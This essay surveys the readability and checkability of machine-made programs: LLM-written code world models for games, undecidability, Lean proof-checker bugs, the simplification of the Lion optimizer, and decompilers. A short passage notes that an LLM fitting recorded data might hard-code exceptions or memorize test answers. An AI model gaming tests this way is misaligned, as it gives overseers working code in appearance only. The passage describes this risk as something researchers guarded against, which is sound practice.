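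Two other systems have nearly the same name. CWM, described in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), is itself an LLM with 32 billion parameters, trained partly on records of Python programs running. The system in *Code World Model* (2026) keeps the state of a visual world in code, but a neural video model draws what the player sees. Neither system has a file where a reader can find the whole world model written as rules.

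### How WorldCoder learns a game

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe a system that learns by playing:

1. Act. The agent starts with at least ten random actions. Later it follows its plans, with a random action 5% of the time.
2. Record. The system stores each state, action, reward and next state.
3. Write. GPT-4 sees a sample of the records and writes Python functions that should reproduce them.
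4. Repair. The system runs the functions on all the records and shows GPT-4 the ones they get wrong, so that it can debug the code.
5. Plan. The planner searches the model for a way to the goal. What happens next goes into the records, and a wrong prediction triggers another repair.

The code must satisfy a second condition, which Tang and colleagues call optimism. The goal must be reachable under the model. If it isn't, GPT-4 must revise the code until it is, and these revisions introduce guesses about the rules that the agent can then test.

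One level from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid games, has a box behind a locked door. After some random actions, the agent's world model covered only turning. GPT-4 guessed that the agent could also walk forward, and the agent bumped into the door. GPT-4 then guessed that the agent could pick up a key by standing on it. The agent could not step onto the key, so the next version of the world model had it pick up objects in front of it. The agent reached the box within 100 actions, while PPO, a standard method for training neural networks to act, had not solved the level after 300 million.

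Tang and colleagues prove that, with a perfect planner and a correct model among the programs the system could write, the agent needs at most

D × (K + 1)

actions to reach the goal. D is the longest distance between any two states, counted in actions, and K is the largest number of records that can each rule out something the others don't. Every failed plan produces a new counterexample within D actions, and there can be at most K of those. The guarantee covers reaching the goal. It doesn't cover the rest of the program, which can stay wrong about anything the agent had no need to try.

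### A transition function that fits on a page

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Tang and colleagues print the transition function that WorldCoder learned for it. This version has the same logic but is shorter:

```
def transition(state, action):
    dx, dy = STEP[action]        # for example, up is (0, -1)
    x, y = player.x + dx, player.y + dy
    if wall_at(x, y):
        return state
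    box = box_at(x, y)
    if box:
        if wall_at(x + dx, y + dy) or box_at(x + dx, y + dy):
            return state
        box.x, box.y = x + dx, y + dy
    player.x, player.y = x, y
    return state
```

A reader who knows the game can check the function in a minute or two. Walls stop the player. A box moves one square if the square beyond it is free, so the player can't push two boxes at once. The player can't pull boxes. The function doesn't use the number of boxes or the size of the level, so it should work on levels with more boxes, and in the experiments it did. The reader can also see that it has no rule for the edge of the grid, so it is correct only if walls surround the level.

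WorldCoder wrote its Sokoban model after 50 actions, using about $15 worth of GPT-4. GPT-4 certainly knew the game already, but when it chose moves directly, it solved only about 15% of basic levels. Tang and colleagues added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned those too.

Its model of AlfWorld, a simulated household, has more than 250 lines and is much harder to check. Three functions contain the same code for opening a container, and `move_and_heat` contains only a comment. `move_and_pickup` is described as moving the agent to an object, but it works only if the agent is already there. It also erases the object's location, while `move_and_put` requires the object and the agent to be in the same place, so an agent using these two functions could never put anything down. The agent did complete tasks that require putting objects down, so other code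 presumably handles this, and a reader has to work out which code is in use. Repeated repair leaves redundant and faulty code like this, much like the bloat in evolved programs. Tang and colleagues suggest that a library of shared functions would be better.

### One program improved by tree search

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) also have an LLM write one complete program, but they search more widely for it. Their method grows a tree of programs. At each step, the LLM keeps the opening lines of a program and writes a new continuation, improves a program after seeing one wrong prediction, or fixes a program that crashes. A search rule divides the effort between promising branches and less explored ones.

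They tested it on 18 environments, each with a written description and usually ten recorded games. Accuracy is the average of three scores for each record, based on whether the program correctly predicted the next state, the reward, and whether the game ended. Return measures how well a planner plays when it uses the program, where 0 is random play and 1 is the same planner using the true environment.

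| Method and LLM | Accuracy, discrete actions | Return | Accuracy, continuous actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| WorldCoder's method, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Tree search, Llama 3 70B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| WorldCoder's method, Llama 3 70B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, mostly involve physics, which is difficult to write as code from a description. The researchers measured accuracy on the same records they used to guide the repairs, so return is the more independent measure.

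Return is also lower than accuracy throughout, often because the programs fail to recognize the end of a game. For example, in a game that lasts 100 moves and gives a reward only for winning on the last one, a program that gets every move right but never predicts the win would miss two of 300 scores (three per move), for an accuracy of 99.3%. It would still be useless to a planner, because no plan seems to lead to a reward. In a simplified monster-fighting game, planning with a program that had 64% accuracy did slightly worse than random play, one with 71% got a return of 0.31, and only a perfect one did as well as the true environment.

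A single program is easier to follow because everything happens in one place and in a fixed order. A reader who suspects a missing win condition can go straight to the line that should contain it. Code for a familiar environment is easier still to check, because the reader can compare it with a published version. But a program that is 91% accurate looks as tidy as a perfect one, with nothing to mark the wrong lines.

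### Thousands of lines of small rules

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that searching for one large program is hopeless even for Atari video games, let alone the real world. Their system has an LLM write hundreds of small functions, each about one feature of one kind of object. For example, one rule gives the player a horizontal velocity of −1 when they stand on a conveyor belt and press nothing. The system combines the rules by multiplying their predictions:

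p(next state) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

Here pᵢ is the prediction of rule i and θᵢ is its weight. The system fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes rules with weights below 0.01. A rule whose condition isn't met assigns equal probability to all outcomes, so it has no effect.

The table compares PoE-World with WorldCoder. The first three rows are for *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game in which a score of 100 means collecting the first key. In *Pong*, the worst possible score is −21.

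| | WorldCoder | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Under 100 | Over 4,000 |
| New frames predicted entirely correctly | 10% | 31% |
| Features of moving objects predicted correctly | 58% | 76% |
| Score in *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 100 |
| Score in *Pong* | −17.0 | −12.3 |

WorldCoder's shorter program let the player fly around the map and fire bullets, an ability the real game doesn't have. The program was shorter because it left out most of the game, so the longer model is more accurate here.

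Individual rules are pleasant to read. One lists the vertical velocities of a jump to the right as −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. These add up to zero, so a reader can confirm that the player lands at the height they started from.

The rules are much harder to read together. Suppose one rule gives a velocity of −2 a probability of 90% and a velocity of 0 a probability of 10%, and another rule reverses these probabilities. With equal weights, the two velocities are equally likely. If the first rule has twice the weight of the second, the products are 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 for −2 and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 for 0, so −2 gets a probability of 90%. The reader can't tell from the text of the rules which one has more influence. They need the weights and every other rule about the same velocity. Even the conveyor belt rule covers only a player who presses nothing, so what happens to a player who presses "left"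 depends on other rules.

PoE-World also has constraints that exclude impossible scenes. They raised the number of successful attempts at *Montezuma's Revenge* from two of nine to five of nine, but accuracy only rose from 30% to 31%. According to a comment in the code, the player's body "must align" with the centre of a rope. Taken literally, this is misleading, because a scene only has to satisfy one of the constraints. The system joins them with "or" because the game sometimes breaks them.

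### Abstract operators above low-level code

A third design has two levels. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced TheoryCoder, which learned low-level Python code but relied on people to write the higher-level abstract actions. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, in which an LLM also writes the abstract actions.

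An abstract action, or operator, consists of conditions and effects. For example, the hand-written operator `unlock` requires that the agent holds a key, that the key fits the door and that the door is locked. Its effect is that the door is unlocked. One planner finds a sequence of operators, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door. A second planner uses the Python transition function to turn each operator into steps and turns. Small Python functions called predicates link the two planning levels by checking whether a statement like "the agent holds the key" is true.

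By reusing operators, TheoryCoder-2 used about 122,000 tokens over 13 tasks, compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder. TheoryCoder-2 was also the only system to solve two of three larger levels that combined picking up keys with unlocking doors, and every system failed the third.

The operators are the most readable part of any of these models. Ahmed and colleagues judged them similar to hand-written ones, but noted that there is no systematic way to measure their quality. The readability came partly from people, whose prompts gave the LLM examples of good operators and told it not to propose spatial relations such as "from" and "to". Ahmed and colleagues call the examples crucial for getting the right level of detail. Some operators still combine several steps under one name, such as `attack`, which covers picking up a wand, aiming it and shooting.

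The links between the levels are less reliable. In one version, the LLM wrote predicates that assumed an open door would disappear from the state description, when it actually stayed there under a different name. The operators can look correct even when the predicates they depend on give wrong answers.

The printed low-level code also has two problems. Under the task description given to the LLM, the agent can't share a square with an object, but the rule for moving forward checks only for walls and doors, so the agent can step onto a key. According to the first comment, the function copies the state to avoid modifying the original, but this kind of Python copy still shares the lists inside the state, so picking up a key changes both. Unless the planner makes its own full copies, trying out a pickup in one branch of its search removes the key from the other branches.

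### Board games and ARC-AGI-3

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had an LLM translate a game's written rules and some recorded play into Python for a conventional planner to use. On new board games, this worked better than letting the LLM choose moves itself. Programs of this kind usually have a fixed outline. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires separate functions for applying a move, listing legal moves, identifying whose turn it is, returning the rewards and returning what each player can see. People chose these divisions and names, so a reader knows where to look for each rule.

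Lehrach and colleagues accepted a program if it predicted randomly played games accurately. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tested that standard with rules that seldom come up, and found that passing it doesn't show that a model is good enough to play with. A random player rarely reaches the positions where such a rule matters, but a good opponent will aim for them. This is the same weakness as the missing win condition, and a reader with the rulebook could find it without playing.

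ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) gave an agent a loop much like WorldCoder's and told it to keep refactoring its world model into simpler code, as a practical substitute for minimising description length. The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4. The refactoring could make the programs easier to read, since it counteracts the clutter left by repeated repairs, but these scores don't measure readability.

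### A door that opens for the wrong reason

The crudest way to fit the records is to add an exception for each counterexample. If the agent fails to move into a locked door at column 5, row 3, the LLM could write:

`if (x, y) == (5, 3): return state`

A program that hard-codes a door's coordinates reproduces the recorded data but is wrong on every level where the door is somewhere else. A reader would spot the bare coordinates at once. Dainese and colleagues guarded against a similar risk when they tried their method on ordinary programming problems. They kept half of the tests out of the LLM's prompts because it could have memorized the expected answers.

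WorldCoder's final program for the locked-door level contains a subtler case. When the agent tries to open a door, the program checks only this:

`door.color == agent.carrying.color`

The code opens the door if the colours match, without checking whether the agent is carrying a key. According to MiniGrid's *API Reference*, an agent needs a key of the same colour to open a locked door, but needs no key if the door is closed and unlocked.

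| Door in front of the agent | Agent carries | Real game | Learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, green | Green key | Opens | Opens |
| Locked, green | Green ball | Stays locked | Opens |
| Closed, green | Red key | Opens | Stays closed |
| Closed, green | Nothing | Opens | Crashes |

On this level, the agent can bring only the matching key to the locked door, so the colour test works. An earlier version of the program, which GPT-4 wrote as a guess before the agent had opened any door, required a key. A later revision dropped that condition. The repair step checks whether the code fits the recorded data, and both versions did.

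### What reading and testing each miss

More play on the same level would never expose the mistake about the green ball, because the level has no ball to carry. A reader can find it by asking why the code doesn't mention keys. The same program treats lava as a wall, so a planner using it would plan as if walking into lava were harmless. In MiniGrid the agent can enter lava, which ends the game with no reward. Another function is supposed to look for obstacles between the agent and an object, but its loop runs zero times when the object is directly in front of the agent. This error does no damage on this level, so no test there would reveal it, but someone who reused the function elsewhere might rely on a check that never happens.

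Testing is better than reading at catching the crash in the last row of the table. Few readers would notice that the code checks the colour of an object the agent may not be holding, but an agent that tries the door empty-handed triggers the crash immediately. Testing also settles questions that can't be settled by reading the code. Moving up subtracts one from y in WorldCoder's Sokoban program, while facing up means adding one in TheoryCoder-2's program. Either can be right, depending on how the game numbers its rows, and a single recorded move is enough to decide. Although each rule may be easy to follow, predicting the result of hundreds of moves is harder, as it is with any program.

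The case for reading these models currently rests on examples like these. Tang and colleagues call their Sokoban code "human-understandable" and argue that code allows auditing because people designed programming languages to be read. Dainese and colleagues recommend that a human expert always check the generated code before anyone uses it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe their model as an interpretable interface. None of these groups, nor Ahmed and colleagues, reports asking people to find errors in a learned model, predict its behavior or repair it. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the true rules of these games are known. Researchers could give programmers a model with errors like the one in the door rule, and compare the errors they find in an hour with those that an hour of automated play finds.

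## Readable text and predictable behaviour

Some other programs, like world models, are easier to follow than to predict. Some are only half a dozen lines long, with no invented functions or misleading names, yet nobody can foresee how they will behave.

### A loop that may not stop

```
def collatz(n):
    while n != 1:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
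    return n
```

The function takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, replaces it by 3n + 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches a peak of 9,232. A beginner can follow every line and knows the answer in advance, since 1 is the only value the function can return.

The Collatz conjecture is that it always returns. Extensive testing has found no exception, as Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, but the conjecture remains unproved. On 1 December 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematics network Mathstodon, suggested that it is perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics done by AI agents, lists a partial result by Lech Mazur, checked in Lean, that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n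 reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. That limit is 34 steps for both 26 and 27, but only 26 reaches 1 within it.

A small edit can settle the matter. Vasilyev (2026), in *Up or down at every integer*, studies what happens when some numbers go down instead of up, or the reverse. Suppose the program tests for this case before the other two:

```
if n % 16 in (9, 15):
    n = (n + 1) // 2
```

Vasilyev proves that every starting number now reaches 1. The edit changes what happens to one number in eight, and 27 reaches 1 in ten steps (82, 41, 21, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1). A different edit, which sends at most 35 of the first million numbers up instead of down and continues in the same way, makes the sequence from 2 grow without limit. The edited program that always stops is harder to read than the original, because few readers could guess why it uses 9 and 15, but its behaviour is much easier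 to predict.

### Ten instructions and 47 million steps

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. At each step its current state and the symbol under its head determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. This one has five states and starts in state A on a tape full of 0s:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
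| A | Write 1, go right, B | Write 1, go left, C |
| B | Write 1, go right, C | Write 1, go right, B |
| C | Write 1, go right, D | Write 0, go left, E |
| D | Write 1, go left, A | Write 1, go left, D |
| E | Write 1, go right, halt | Write 0, go left, A |

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, Marxen and Buntrock found this machine in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps. Researchers proved only in 2024 that it is the five-state "busy beaver", the five-state machine that runs longest before halting.

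Staring at the table won't reveal this. A better description looks only at the moments when the machine is in state A, just to the left of an unbroken row of n 1s:

- If n = 3m, the next such row has 5m + 6.
- If n = 3m + 1, the next such row has 5m + 9.
- If n = 3m + 2, the machine halts.

Starting from 0, the rows have 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284 ones. The last number is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine stops. If the remainders were random, the machine would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of lasting this long. A reader learns far more about the machine from the three rules than from its ten instructions, but still has to work through the numbers to find out when it stops.

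The six-state problem remains unsolved. One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. BusyBeaverWiki calls this a Collatz-like problem, and nobody can settle the six-state case without solving it. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that the longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than standard notation can express.

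### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` could decide this. Then we could write a program that takes `p`, runs forever if `halts(p, p)` is true, and stops otherwise. Given its own text as input, this program would run forever if `halts` returned true and stop if it returned false, so `halts` would be wrong in both cases.

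In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything a reader might ask about a program's behaviour. Let C be a set of functions that programs can compute, where a function is undefined on any input for which its program never halts. Rice's theorem states that if C contains at least one such function but not all of them, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to C.

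For example, C might contain just the function that reverses every list. Suppose an algorithm `reverses(p)` could recognize all the programs that compute it. To find out whether some program `q` halts on input `w`, write:

```
def r(xs):
    q(w)
    return reverse(xs)
```

If `q` halts on `w`, then `r` reverses every list and `reverses(r)` is true. If `q` runs forever, `r` never returns anything and `reverses(r)` is false. So `reverses` would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument works for any C that excludes the function that is undefined everywhere. If C includes that function, the same argument applies to the functions outside C.

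Both lines of `r` are easy to read. All the difficulty lies in whether the program ever gets to the second one.

The theorem concerns what a program computes, so an algorithm can still decide questions about the program's text, such as whether it calls `fold`. An algorithm can also check behaviour up to a limit, such as whether a program halts within a million steps. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. Researchers have analysed all of the about 17 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table. In October 2026, Darth Sahara reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* that a Google DeepMind system had found and formally proved regularities in the behaviour of 11 Turing machines.

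Even for a particular program, a given set of axioms may not settle whether it halts. theHigherGeometer relayed news of a 192-state machine, found with GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, contradicts itself. If New Foundations is consistent, the machine runs forever, but New Foundations cannot prove that it does. According to theHigherGeometer, it seemed in September that the smallest known machine whose halting is undecided by ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics, had 549 states. Learned programs are unlikely to contain anything like these machines by accident, but they can easily contain a loop like the Collatz iteration.

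### `fold` stops, general recursion may not

Designers can avoid the halting problem by choosing a language in which every program halts. `fold` calls a function once for each item of a list, so it finishes if the list is finite and each call finishes. By the same reasoning, any program whose only loops are `map` and `fold` over finite lists halts, even if those loops are nested.

The language also needs types, which record what kind of input each function accepts. An untyped language allows `((λ (x) (x x)) (λ (x) (x x)))`, which runs forever because evaluating it produces the same expression again. DreamCoder's programs are typed, which rules out this expression.

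In most of their list experiments, Ellis and colleagues "sequestered" recursion inside primitives such as `map` and `fold`. When they started instead from a few primitives of 1959 Lisp, they included `Y`, with which a program can in principle express any recursive function, including ones that never end. In the version of `map` built with `Y`, the recursive call is `(self (cdr xs))`. Without `cdr`, the function would process the first item again and again. `fold` prevents this mistake because it moves along the list automatically.

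The two versions of `map` are about equally clear to a reader who knows both notations. The choice of primitives therefore affects predictability separately from readability.

Library learning can restore some of the lost guarantee that programs halt. In the library that DreamCoder built from `Y`, all the other recursive functions are built on `fold` or `unfold`. These layers make the library tiring to read, but a reader who wants to know whether the functions halt has only two uses of `Y` to examine. `fold` always halts on a finite list. `unfold` halts only if its stopping condition eventually becomes true, so each use of it needs its own argument.

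A program that is guaranteed to halt may still stop with an error, as `maximum` does when it tries to take the first item of an empty list. It may also take impractically long. A `fold` that doubles the length of its result at every item turns a list of 100 items into one of more than 10³⁰.

Some questions about a program's behaviour are undecidable even when the program always halts. With ordinary arithmetic and lists, a `fold` can simulate any program `q` for as many steps as its input list has items, then return 1 if `q` has halted and 0 if it hasn't. This `fold` always halts, but it returns 0 for every list exactly when `q` never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every `q`.

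### When outputs become inputs

A planner that uses a code world model feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next. If the model predicts each state correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, n predictions in a row are all correct with probability pⁿ.

| Correct per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
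| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | Practically never |

The assumption of independence is often wrong. WorldCoder's door rule makes no mistakes until the agent carries a green ball to a locked green door, and then makes the same one every time. Some errors also don't matter. PoE-World predicted only 31% of new frames entirely correctly, so the formula would give it about a 1 in 350 chance of getting five in a row. It still planned a route to the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, presumably because most of the details it got wrong didn't affect the route.

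Errors can also grow when the code is perfect and only the starting point is slightly off. Take a world with a single number x between 0 and 1 and this transition function:

x′ = 4x(1 − x)

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

On average the difference roughly doubles at each step, so after 20 steps it is about a million times larger and the prediction is useless. Measuring x again every few steps helps, while reading the formula more carefully does not. Similarly, an agent can observe the real state after each move and plan again.

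### Short code that programmers misread

Readers often misunderstand individual lines of code. In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) collected tiny patterns, which they called "atoms of confusion", from C programs known to be confusing. They asked 73 participants to work out by hand what short pieces of code do. Participants made significantly more mistakes on pieces that contained an atom than on pieces that computed the same thing without it. A second experiment, with 43 participants, tested the effect of removing atoms from larger programs.

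The patterns look harmless, so a reader who misreads one will probably feel no doubt and have no reason to look again. In C, for example, `printf("%d", 013)` prints 11 because a leading zero means the number is in base eight. After `y = x++`, `y` has the old value of `x`, although `x` has increased by one.

DreamCoder's language has no `x++`, but learned code has other features that might confuse readers, such as the two meanings of `$2` in `fn_43` and the dot that LILO's LLM mistook for a period. Following the C experiment, researchers could measure the effect of each feature separately by showing people two versions of a function that differ only in that feature.

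### What each kind of check leaves unread

Programmers add other safeguards because reading code is unreliable. EC²'s function for testing whether a list contains k, called `contains` here, is a good example to try them on. It is short and always halts, but it gives the wrong answer for empty lists.

| Safeguard | Use on `contains` | Does it reveal the error? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
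| Type | Requires a list and a number, returns true or false | No | Which answer is right |
| Contract, a condition that the program checks as it runs | A list that contains k must not be empty | Yes, at the first call that breaks it | Inputs that haven't come up yet |
| Chosen tests | Compare answers for a few lists | Only if someone thinks of an empty list | All other inputs |
| Exhaustive small tests | Try all lists of up to three digits with every digit as k | Yes, within 11,110 calls | Longer lists |
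| Machine-checked proof | Show that the result is true exactly when k is in l | Yes, because the proof fails | Whether the statement is the right one |

Only the proof covers every input. It can also save a reader much of the work of understanding nested libraries. A reader who has a proved statement about `filter` can rely on it in `maximum` without rereading the code of `filter`, and the same holds at each further layer. VeriBase, which has thousands of theorems about stored code, already works this way.

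Someone still has to read the statement carefully. If the proof fails, a person or an LLM might repair `contains`, or might instead prove the statement only for non-empty lists. That theorem is true, but a note saying "proved correct" would leave out the exception for empty lists.

### Proofs that nobody reads in full

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked" down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. LLMs now write more of these proofs than anyone could read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code is an important signal only after certain tests have been run, which in many cases nobody had yet done systematically.

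In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary language. An accepted Lean proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean. The argument in the accompanying paper, which is what people read, could still be wrong, so the translation should be checked too.

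The checker is also a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help, that Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the component that verifies every proof. An unrelated bug let it pass a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, as well. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug.

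Paulson took the episode as evidence against independent checkers, and knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI specialized in security had found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems well worth having, though it may not catch every error.

Lean's developers responded with more verification. Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency, under "heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians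 used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, but con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could contain bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug in how it splits text, not in the kernel. To reduce the risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to get past two compilers, which are unlikely to share the same bug.

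## Rewriting machine-made programs into readable ones

Breitner's Rust translation of con-leche changed the form of a program without changing what it does, to protect against bugs. People can also rewrite programs this way to make them easier to read. They let a search, a compiler or a neural network produce a program in any form, then clean it up.

Cleaning up a machine-made program involves several tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Software can delete code that has no effect by tracing which lines the output depends on. Simplifying an expression takes algebra. Recovering structure means finding the loops, types and functions a person would have used, and recovering names means finding words for them, as in LILO's naming step. Rewriting also requires checking that the program still does the same thing. DreamCoder's refactoring guarantees this, because evaluating the new function calls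 gives back the original code, but most rewriting does not.

### Lion: from 21 statements to six

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. At each step the rule receives the weights `w`, the gradient `g` (how the error would change with each weight), a learning rate `lr` that scales the adjustment, and two variables, `m` and `v`, that store information between steps.

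The search started from AdamW, a widely used optimizer, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time. Some improvements need several such edits, so the search also kept statements that did nothing yet. By the end of a run, about 70% of statements had no effect. Here is the program that became Lion, with its numbers rounded and three variables renamed:

```
g = clip(g, lr)
m = clip(m, lr)          # no effect
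a = sqrt(0.627)          # no effect
b = sign(v)              # no effect
b = v - v                # no effect
g = arcsin(g)
m = interp(g, v, 0.9)
c = m * m
v = interp(g, m, 1.109)
a = tanh(a)              # no effect
lr = lr * 0.000217
update = m * lr
c = sqrt(c)
update = update / c
wd = lr * 0.46
c = square(c)            # no effect
wd = wd * w
m = cosh(update)
lr = tan(1.457)          # no effect
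update = update + wd
lr = cos(a)              # no effect
return update, m, v
```

`interp(x, y, a)` stands for (1 − a)x + ay, and `clip` shrinks the gradient if it is too large. `wd` is weight decay, which pulls the weights gently towards zero.

Software identified the eight statements that had no effect by recording which statements each returned value depends on. Multiplying everything by `lr` once, at the end, reduced the other 13 statements to 12. People had to simplify the program further, and some of their changes did not preserve its behaviour exactly.

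| Change | Reason | Same results? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete eight statements | Nothing returned depends on them | Yes |
| Delete `cosh` | The next call replaces `m` before using it | Yes, over a whole training run |
| Replace the square, root and division by `sign` | m/√(m²) is 1 or −1 | Yes, unless m is 0 |
| Delete `clip` and `arcsin` | Quality didn't drop without them | Not exactly |
| Compute `v` directly from `g` and the old `v` | `m` is only an intermediate step | Not after rounding |

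The automatic analysis kept `cosh` because it processed one call at a time, and each call returns `m`. A person who looked at two calls in a row could see that the value is never used.

The rounding matters more than one might expect. Substituting the first of these lines into the second gives

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m ≈ 0.002g + 0.998v

Chen and colleagues put the last weight at about 0.99, the product of 0.9 and 1.1. With that weight, the published optimizer's running average reflects roughly the last 100 gradients. The program that the search found uses a weight of 0.998, so its average reflects roughly the last 500.

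The order of deletions can matter too. `arcsin` is undefined outside the range from −1 to 1, and `clip` probably kept the gradient within that range. A simplifier that tried deleting `clip` before `arcsin` might have made the program fail and marked `clip` as essential.

The published version of Lion has six statements, which fit on three lines in ordinary notation:

```
step = sign(0.1 * gradient + 0.9 * momentum)
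momentum = 0.01 * gradient + 0.99 * momentum
update = lr * (step + decay * weight)
```

A reader can see from the rewritten program that Lion averages recent gradients, keeps only the sign of the result, and moves every weight by the same amount, apart from weight decay. This is harder to see in the original program, where the word `sign` appears in a line that has no effect. The variable names don't help either, because the program stores momentum in `v`, whereas AdamW stores it in `m`.

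The short version isn't equivalent to the long one, so the researchers had to test it as a separate optimizer. In one comparison, an image classifier trained with Lion reached 80.77% accuracy, against 80.12% with AdamW. When they simplified Lion further by replacing its two averages with one, accuracy fell to 79.54% or 79.90%, depending on the weight.

*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt jump of the sign function can cause convergence problems, and describes a refined Lion that uses an arctangent in its update rule. The part to change would have been much harder to find in the original 21-statement program. A separate evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced sign-based updates, which suggests that the lesson isn't specific to one program.

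### Decompiled code can look right and be wrong

Decompilers do a similar job on machine code. A compiler discards comments, most names and many types, and a decompiler tries to reconstruct source code from what is left. Conventional decompilers such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra follow fixed rules. Newer systems have an LLM translate the machine code or tidy up a conventional decompiler's output. According to *DecompileBench* (2025), the LLM-written code looks coherent, but reverse engineers, who analyse programs without the source code, doubt that it behaves the same as the original program.

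*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two conventional tools. The original function checks five numbers in turn and reports the first one that isn't positive. The decompiler Angr produced a tidy chain of conditions but declared the numbers as unsigned, so they can't be negative. A first input of −3 should end the checks at once, but it is read as the unsigned 32-bit number 4,294,967,293, so the checks continue.

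Ghidra's version is correct but ugly. It ends with `return (0 < e) + 4`, which gives 5 if `e` is positive and 4 if it isn't.

The researchers compiled 240 small functions into 640 programs and ran five decompilers on them. Three LLMs compared the results with the original source code and scored several aspects of readability from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for three of them:

| Decompiler | Names and clutter | Structure | Clarity of purpose |
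|---|---|---|---|
| IDA | 5.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Ghidra | 5.4 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| BinaryAI | 5.4 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| RetDec | 4.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Angr | 4.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |

All five tools recover structure better than purpose.

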